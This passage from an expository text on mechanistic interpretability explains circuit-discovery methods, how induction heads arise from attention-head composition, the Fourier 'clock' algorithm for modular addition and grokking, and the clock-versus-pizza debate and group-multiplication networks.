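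### Searching without contrast pairs

Since the choice of corrupted prompt influences the circuit, some researchers have tried to do without one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use paraphrases instead. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, looks for what the paraphrases have in common:

1. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over several paraphrases of the same prompt.
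2. Repeat this for many prompts. For the heads of each layer, and separately for its MLP weights, use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how closely the gradients from different prompts agree.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or exceeded EAP and its variants. Its ten highest-ranked heads for the Mary sentences were all in the published circuit. It ranks heads and weight matrices but does not show which are connected. Zhang and colleagues produced the ranking without contrast pairs but needed them to evaluate it, because the evaluation replaced activations with corrupted ones.

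### Choices for someone running a search

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with thirteen search algorithms and recommends EAP-IG as the default. Two of the thirteen need no contrast pairs. With any of them, researchers have to choose whether to search over nodes or edges. If the nodes are the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, patching every one exactly takes only 156 runs per contrast pair, so an approximation saves little. Searching over edges is worth the extra effort if the claim is about which component feeds which. It also gives smaller circuits, because including a node brings in all its outgoing edges. Those extra edges are probably why node methods did badly in the benchmark.

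Raising the threshold makes the circuit smaller but tends to make it less faithful. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges (about 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small) and at least 85% of the model's performance. Plotting faithfulness for several circuit sizes is safer than relying on one cut-off. Ranking by absolute score keeps components that work against the right answer, which is useful for describing what the model does but not for finding the smallest circuit that performs the task.

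More prompts make the average scores more precise. If an edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean. EAP scores that vary twice as much need 400 prompts for the same precision. This is enough to identify the strongest edges, but one search may include an edge close to the threshold and another may leave it out. Repeating the search on resampled prompts shows which edges change.

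Exact patching is practical once the list of edges is short. Rechecking 650 edges on 100 contrast pairs takes 65,000 runs, compared with 3.2 million for the whole of GPT-2 small. The recheck should include edges well below the cut-off, because patching only the selected edges cannot recover one that the approximation ranked too low, as it did head 4.11. Patching also won't reveal a backup head while the main heads are intact, so some patches have to be repeated with the main heads ablated.

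## Reading an algorithm from attention weights

A list of heads and edges shows which parts of a model produce a behaviour, but not what each head attends to or copies. Wang and colleagues worked this out for the Mary circuit largely by patching and by inspecting attention patterns. In a transformer without MLP layers, researchers can often read it directly from the weights. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 for one- and two-layer models, and found a two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences.

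### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four learned matrices, but they affect the model only through two products. Let $x_t$ be the residual stream at position $t$. Before the softmax, and leaving out a constant rescaling, the head gives position $s$ the score

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

The softmax turns these scores into the attention weights $A_{t,s}$, and the head's output at $t$ is

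$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The *QK matrix* (query–key) determines which tokens an attention head attends to, and the *OV matrix* (output–value) determines what it copies from them. Researchers can study the two matrices separately. If they record the attention weights and hold them fixed, the output of an attention-only model is a linear function of its input tokens.

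In a one-layer model, $x_s$ is just the embedding of the token at $s$. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and $e_s$ a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of that token. The logits at position $t$ are then

$$W_U W_E\, e_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, e_s$$

The first term is what a transformer with no layers would compute. Each head contributes two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The table $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect that attending to a given token has on every logit. The formula leaves out biases and layer normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues did. In their models, a token's position affects the attention scores but is not part of the residual stream.

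### One layer: skip-trigrams

Together, a head's two tables describe *skip-trigrams*, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token make a certain next token more likely. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "in", the model may raise the logit of "mind".

Most heads in the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied copy tokens. They attend to tokens that could plausibly come next and raise those tokens' logits. To count such heads, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but 10 of the model's 12 heads had mostly positive ones. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can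 still make some tokens lower their own logits.

The tables also explain some of the model's odd mistakes. Suppose that one head helps with both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK matrix must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV matrix must make "keep" increase the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head cannot link "in" to "mind" alone, so it also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights, but did not measure how much they reduced the model's performance.

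Even this simple model is hard to grasp as a whole. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. The attention to "keep" also depends on every other token in the text, because the softmax divides attention among them. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding to that of someone who can query a large database but cannot hold its contents in mind.

A one-layer model has no general way to continue a repeated sequence. In the sequence A B C A, for example, the repetition suggests that B comes next. To find B, a head at the last position would have to attend more strongly to the token after the earlier A. But its score for B depends only on the tokens A and B, and nothing at B's position records what came before. The head can copy B only if training has made B a plausible successor of A.

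### How one head can use another's output

In a two-layer model, the second layer reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's outputs. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a later head can use an earlier one:

- *Q-composition*: the earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and so what it looks for.
- *K-composition*: the earlier head's output changes the keys, and so which positions match.
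- *V-composition*: the later head copies what the earlier head brought to a position. The pair then acts like one additional head, with its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix.

K-composition solves the problem of finding B. It adds this term to the second head's score for position $s$:

$$x_t^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)} \sum_{r \le s} A^{(1)}_{s,r}\, x_r$$

Here $x$ stands for the token embeddings, and the superscripts mark the layer. If the first head always attends to the preceding position, the sum is simply $x_{s-1}$, and the term becomes

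$$x_t^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, x_{s-1}$$

The score for each position now compares the current token with the token before that position. If the product of the two matrices gives high scores to identical tokens, the second head will attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence.

### The induction circuit, step by step

In this example, the sequence A B C A follows a special start token, as in the models that Elhage and colleagues used. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* copies the identity of each token to the next position. It adds this information to the residual stream in different directions from the embedding of the token at that position.

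| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | nothing useful |
| 1 | A | "the token before was the start token" |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" |
| 4 | A | "the token before was C" |

The second layer contains the *induction head*. At position 4, it works as follows:

1. Its query represents the current token, A.
2. Its keys represent the information in the right-hand column, so only position 2 matches.
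3. It attends to position 2 and copies the token there, B, to position 4.
4. The unembedding turns this copy into a higher logit for B.

If B does come next, the same steps predict C, so the circuit can repeat a long passage token by token. If nothing matches, the head attends to the start token and adds almost nothing.

The matching position has to score well above the others for the induction head to put nearly all its attention on B. If it scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the head puts $e^5/(e^5+4) \approx 97\%$ of its attention on B. With a score of 2, that falls to 65%.

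The first A matters only because it makes position 2 match. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient-based attribution can overlook it. If the match scores 10, the attention on B is 0.9998 and its slope with respect to the score is about 0.0002, so a small change to the first A has almost no effect. But replacing that A with another token would remove the match and spread the attention evenly, leaving 20% on B.

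The circuit needs only two attention heads, one in each of two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model with only these heads and no MLPs, which learned to look up an item's label from earlier pairs of items and labels.

### Why researchers test it on random tokens

In ordinary text, a model may continue a phrase correctly because it saw the phrase in training. Researchers therefore generate a sequence of random tokens and repeat it. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, so a random one has almost certainly never appeared in the training data. No method can predict the first copy better than chance. In the second copy, an induction head that follows the algorithm should attend to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. A head that had only learned which words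 plausibly follow others would not do this.

Elhage and colleagues repeated random sequences three times, and the induction heads behaved as predicted. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) used 256 random tokens followed by a copy and measured how much the repetition raised the log probability of the right token. One-layer attention-only models stayed near zero throughout training, while two-layer models improved abruptly and reached 3.46 on average, equivalent to making the right token about 32 times as probable.

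The test is now also used as a definition. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) call a head an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one before and raises that token's logit. In practice, heads meet this definition to varying degrees. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), for example, counts a head as an induction head if it puts more than 0.3 of its attention on the right position, and as a previous-token head if it puts more than 0.5 on the previous token.

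The definition specifies what a head does but not how. If every repeated block had the same length, a head could meet it by always attending a fixed distance back. Varying the length rules that out, but other mechanisms could still produce the same pattern.

### What the early studies showed

For small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues had evidence from the weights as well as from behaviour. They predicted that an induction head should have positive eigenvalues in both its OV table, for copying, and its K-composition term, for matching identical tokens. All the induction heads in their two-layer model had both. Although they had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, the check was not circular, because strong composition does not by itself make the eigenvalues positive.

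They measured composition by comparing the size of the matrix product with the sizes of its factors:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

The original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, but the code that measured composition had a bug. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this model had more than the minimal circuit.

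Olsson and colleagues then made a much broader claim. They proposed that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters, and graded their own evidence:

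| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mainly from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run ablations on the large models because testing every head would have taken too much compute.

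A second experiment changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The mixing gives a head the information that the previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment supports the idea that ordinary one-layer models fail to develop in-context learning because they lack a record of the previous token.

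In large models, the main evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is timing. Induction heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same period, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) to about 0.4, where it stayed. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that other heads that depend on composition may have formed at the same time, and larger models have room for more of them.

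They also found heads in a 40-layer model that pass the random-token test and do something more abstract. One attends to the corresponding word in another language when the text contains a translation. Another was tested on lines of made-up text that each followed one of four patterns, and it put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right pattern. These cases make it plausible that the same heads do more than literal copying, but a few selected examples cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning such heads explain.

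### Another algorithm with the same attention pattern

GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, which makes a second kind of induction possible. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 uses it. On the sequence A B C A, it works like this:

1. At position 4, an earlier head attends to the previous A and copies its position, 1.
2. The induction head's query shifts this position forward by one, to 2.
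3. The induction head attends to position 2 and copies B.

This second algorithm uses Q-composition instead of K-composition. The induction head attends to the same place and predicts the same token with either algorithm, so neither the random-token test nor the attention pattern can distinguish them. To do that, researchers would have to find out whether the earlier head passes on a token or a position. The induction heads in the Mary circuit depend on previous-token heads through their keys, which fits K-composition.

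The weights of GPT-2 small are also harder to read. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that the composition measure above was too noisy to pick out connections that earlier work had established by patching. The connections became much clearer when they used a singular value decomposition to split each head's matrices into 64 simple components, each reading from one direction and writing to another. For instance, one component of S-inhibition head 8.6 composed with name mover 9.9 far more strongly than the other 63 did. For most of the S-inhibition heads, deleting the strongest component reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

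Merullo and colleagues used such components to recover almost the whole Mary circuit without running the model. They started from connections that others had already found, so they did not discover the circuit from weights alone. The method worked for Q- and V-composition but not for the K-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads, which the textbook circuit relies on.

Induction heads are a small share of the attention heads in such models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts 3 to 6 among the 144 heads of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, depending on the threshold, 11 of 384 in Pythia-410M, and 3 of 128 in Pythia-1B, so the number does not consistently grow with model size.

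### Trained models often use more than the textbook circuit

Some small models learn the two-step circuit in its simple form. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads at the same time as the loss dropped. Other trained models use extra parts.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with MLP layers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten possible states and its own transition probabilities. To predict the next state in a sequence from an unfamiliar chain, the model has to use what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. For example, if A was followed by B three times and by C once, B is the better guess after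 the next A.

Models trained on enough different chains learned to do this with an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. Gibson and colleagues then traced the connections by mean-ablating one edge at a time. As expected, the first attention layer recorded the previous state. But information reached the second layer's queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP layer.

The task does not require a route through an MLP. Gibson and colleagues also built a simplified attention-only model with eight parameters, besides those for relative position, and it learned the same behaviour. Almost all of its learning went into two parameters, one for attention to the previous state and one for matching. The full transformer does the same matching, but multiplying its two heads' matrices would miss the main route between them, which passes through the MLP's nonlinear function.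 Reading the whole algorithm from the weights would require explaining what that MLP computes, as researchers have done for some models trained on arithmetic.

With fewer than about 94 training chains, the model did not form an induction head. Instead, it memorised the chains and used each sequence to identify which chain had produced it. In the version of this method that used pairs of neighbouring states, the second attention layer spread its attention widely and averaged information about the pairs. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from another sequence, the model predicted according to that other sequence's chain. A model can therefore improve with more context without using induction heads, which is a reason for caution about the correlational evidence from large models.

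Extra heads can help when a token has occurred several times. In the sequence A B C A D C A, the minimal circuit divides its attention between B and D, because both followed an A. A circuit that also compares the token before A would prefer D, because C comes before both the final A and the A that D followed. Catruna and Radoi found extra heads of this kind in attention-only diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The circuit they found has a previous-token head and a next-token head, plus weaker heads that attend two positions away. Removing one of the weaker heads lowered the induction score by only 0.4 to 0.7 nats, compared with about 2 for one of the main heads. But the score rose from 2.28 when one neighbour on each side matched the earlier passage to 4.29 when two did.

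A single head can also have internal structure. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) express a head's weights as a sum of simple actions, such as "attend to the previous position" or "match the token that an earlier head copied". In a two-layer attention-only model, three actions make up the induction circuit: attending to the previous token, matching it with the current one, and outputting the token found. A fourth recalls associations memorised in training. When Musat and colleagues restricted training to these four actions, the model learned in much the same way as the unrestricted one.

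They then trained deeper models on a task with two lookups, where the model finds the token that followed A and then the token that followed that one. To find the circuit, they removed every action that did not affect performance. The remaining circuits included a few actions that were not essential to the lookups but slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that treats each head as a single unit cannot separate these actions from the lookups.

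## Recovering the complete algorithm for modular arithmetic

Multiplying weight matrices together explains only the linear parts of a transformer, and an MLP layer is not linear. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what the MLP layer computes in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. The paper traces the model's method of addition from the embedding to the logits. SHAP can't identify this method because it gives the same scores to every model that adds correctly.

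### The model and its algorithm

The input consists of three tokens, the numbers $a$ and $b$ and an equals sign, and the model predicts the answer at the equals sign. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP layer with 512 neurons, each of which applies a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero). Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

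The algorithm represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, much as a clock adds hours. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and let $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ be the angles of the two numbers. The steps are:

1. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$, at five *key frequencies*: $k = 14, 35, 41, 42$ and $52$.
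2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into functions of the total angle, $\alpha+\beta = w_k(a+b)$:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. The output weights compare the sum with every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

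4. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

The third step needs no further nonlinear function, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store.

Take $5+7$ and give all five frequencies a weight of 1. For the answer 12, $a+b-c$ is zero and every cosine is 1. For other answers the cosines partly cancel:

| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Score |
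|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 13 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 28 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 28 and 109, both sixteen steps from 12. The model needs several frequencies because with frequency 14 alone, 12 would score 1 and 20 would score 0.998, which are barely distinguishable. The trained model's weights are unequal and larger than 1, which widens the gap enough to make the right answer almost certain.

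### How attention can multiply

The second step needs products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. An attention head can produce them because it multiplies whatever it copies by an attention weight. The equals sign pays almost no attention to itself, so if its attention to $a$ is $A$, its attention to $b$ is $1-A$. Nanda and colleagues found that each head's attention follows a wave of a single frequency. Leaving out a shift in phase, it has the form

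$$A \approx \tfrac12 + \gamma\,\bigl(\cos(w_k a) - \cos(w_k b)\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. This formula explains about 98% to 99% of the variance in the attention weights. Suppose that the head copies $\cos(w_k a)$ from the first position and $\cos(w_k b)$ from the second. Its output is then

$$A\cos(w_k a) + (1-A)\cos(w_k b) = \tfrac12\bigl(\cos(w_k a)+\cos(w_k b)\bigr) + \gamma\bigl(\cos(w_k a)-\cos(w_k b)\bigr)^2$$

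and expanding the square gives the product $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$.

Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two copy the same information with opposite attention patterns, so the variation in their attention cancels and together they only strengthen the embedding. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP layer.

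### The evidence

A Fourier transform rewrites the embedding as a sum of waves with 56 possible frequencies. Only six frequencies had non-negligible size, and the later parts of the model used five of them. An embedding without periodic structure would have spread over all 56.

The output weights use the same five frequencies. Multiplying the MLP layer's output matrix by the unembedding gives a matrix that maps 512 neurons to 113 logits. Its rank could be as high as 113, but ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each key frequency) reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size. Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto these directions to see what the output weights receive. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were the two products in the first identity of step 2, with coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. The identity requires coefficients of equal size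 and opposite sign, so the result is close to 44.1 times the cosine of the total angle. This cosine explains 93.2% of the variance in that direction, and the equivalent figures for the other nine range from 93.5% to 98.2%.

Most neurons also use only one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Five fitted coefficients explain 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million output logits (113 for each pair of inputs).

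Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ parts of the neurons | $0.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
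| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten output directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten output directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions leaves the model unable to add, but removing everything else slightly improves its performance. This is strong evidence that the algorithm accounts for the right answers. It also means that the formula is not an exact copy of the model, because the model produces some noise as well. The account leaves 79 neurons without a good single-frequency fit. It also omits the direct connection around the MLP layer, because removing that connection does not change the accuracy and the loss remains tiny, though it nearly quadruples.

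### The algorithm forms before test accuracy rises

The model soon reached 100% accuracy on its training examples, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After around 10,000 epochs, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. If we look only at accuracy, the model seems to learn the general method suddenly.

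Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the model. They used two measurements:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. It shows how well the general algorithm works alone.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should spread over all frequencies, so this change should hardly affect them, but it disables the general algorithm.

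These measurements divide the training run into three phases.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | The model memorises the training examples |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high | The general algorithm forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

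In the second phase, the ordinary training loss is flat, but the model relies more and more on the key frequencies to answer its training examples. Test loss stays high because the memorised answers still interfere with new pairs, then drops suddenly when training removes those answers.

Nanda and colleagues attribute this to *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks the weights throughout training. The general algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours the algorithm once it works. When they trained without weight decay or similar regularisation, the model never generalised and excluded loss did not rise. Dropout could replace weight decay in some runs. Grokking also needs limited data. The model generalised immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs, but with 10% or 20% it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

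The two measurements have limited use as warnings of a sudden new ability. Calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished model uses, although Nanda and colleagues suggest getting around this for excluded loss by calculating it for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. They could not use either measurement to predict when the jump would occur.

### Other networks use the same waves at different frequencies

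Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of the model from different random starting weights. All four used the algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies differed between copies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights determine each neuron's frequency.

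Similar waves appear in different models. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model trained on multi-step arithmetic and finds a neuron in the second MLP layer that closely matches a theoretical wave of frequency 11. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar waves in a model that receives pictures of two numbers and draws a picture of their sum. The model's attention layer contains separate sines and cosines for the two numbers, and its MLP layer contains products of these sines and cosines.

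The fit was weaker in models that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout. At the lowest dropout rate, the sum of cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits, even though the models were more than 99% accurate.

### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that some networks use the same waves in a different algorithm, which they named the *pizza* to distinguish it from the original, the *clock*. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention that gave every position the same weight. A head with fixed attention cannot multiply, because its attention weights do not depend on the input.

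The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points on the circle. By a standard identity, their midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Bigr)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the network has to find out which thin slice of the disc contains the midpoint. It can do this with the approximation

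$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

which doubles the angle without multiplying anything. Two ReLU neurons are enough for an absolute value, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The approximation is rough (at 30 degrees it gives 0.37 instead of 0.5), and Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version in their trained networks. The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

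whereas the clock's logit has only the second factor.

The first factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

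Zhong and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on several measures. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similar the gradients for the two input embeddings are, and should be close to 100% for a pizza network. *Distance irrelevance* is near 0 if the right answer's logit depends mainly on $a-b$, as in a pizza network, and higher otherwise.

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
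| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and tried to predict its logits with each formula. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. When they varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, the trained networks changed abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

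Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task passed their strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some embeddings instead formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

### A reply that finds one shape in both

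Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. They group the neurons that share a frequency and study the inputs to the whole group, before the ReLU. Earlier work had found that a neuron's input in the first MLP layer is usually close to

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_L) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_R)$$

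where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are phases that the neuron learns. They prove that the shape of the group's inputs then depends on the phases. If each neuron has equal phases for the two numbers, the inputs for all pairs $(a,b)$ form a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The circle that the clock account predicts at this point cannot occur in either case.

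They tested this on two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one with each kind of attention. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the group they examined, and the inputs formed a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs mostly had $a$ close to $b$, and the two distributions were nearly the same. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, with no attention layer, formed a torus instead. Since flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc, they regard all these networks as versions of one solution.

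To compare deeper layers, they counted holes in the shapes that the activations form. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed space. Networks with ordinary attention and networks with fixed attention went through almost the same sequence of shapes, from a disc to a circle.

These results make it hard to argue that attention produces a completely separate algorithm, but some differences remain. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity, the two kinds of network still had clearly different averages, but their values overlapped too much for the measure to classify every network correctly. They also found that ordinary attention gives some neurons a term that already combines $a$ and $b$. This fits the original model, in which only two of four heads multiplied. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity,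 which would put real networks between the pure pizza and pure clock algorithms.

Their statement that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice" is broader than their experiments support. They trained on 90% of the pairs modulo 59, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 with different optimiser settings. In both accounts, the embedding contains waves and the logits are sums of cosines in $a+b-c$. The accounts differ on the computation in between, which is harder to identify because several mechanisms give similar outputs.

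### Two explanations of the same permutation network

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of elements that one can combine and undo. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways to rearrange five items. Combining two of these means doing one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general version of the clock for any finite group. It uses a *representation*, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements:

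1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply them to get $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$.
3. The logit of $c$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, which is largest when $c = ab$.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so each key frequency corresponds to one representation.

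They tested the idea on a network with one hidden layer trained on $S_5$. The network used two of the group's representations. The *sign* representation is 1 or −1, depending on whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The *standard* representation uses four-by-four matrices. Together, the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard representation of $ab$ from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

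Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 copies. The copies learned different representations, in different numbers and not always in the same order. The researchers concluded that networks share a family of algorithms, but that studying one network does not reveal which members of the family another will use.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different explanation. They noticed that a neuron's input from each rearrangement took only a few distinct values. In a typical case, the neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves a particular item to a particular position. The first rearrangement moves the item to one of five intermediate positions. The second moves exactly one of those five positions to the target. The neuron gives each of these positions a number, such as −4,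 −2, 0, 2 or 4, with opposite signs for the two rearrangements. The numbers cancel if the positions match:

| Where the first rearrangement puts the item | Where the second one takes it from | Neuron's input | Does the item reach the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 2 (−2) | Position 2 (+2) | 0 | Yes |
| Position 2 (−2) | Position 1 (+4) | 2 | No |
| Position 2 (−2) | Position 4 (−2) | −4 | No |

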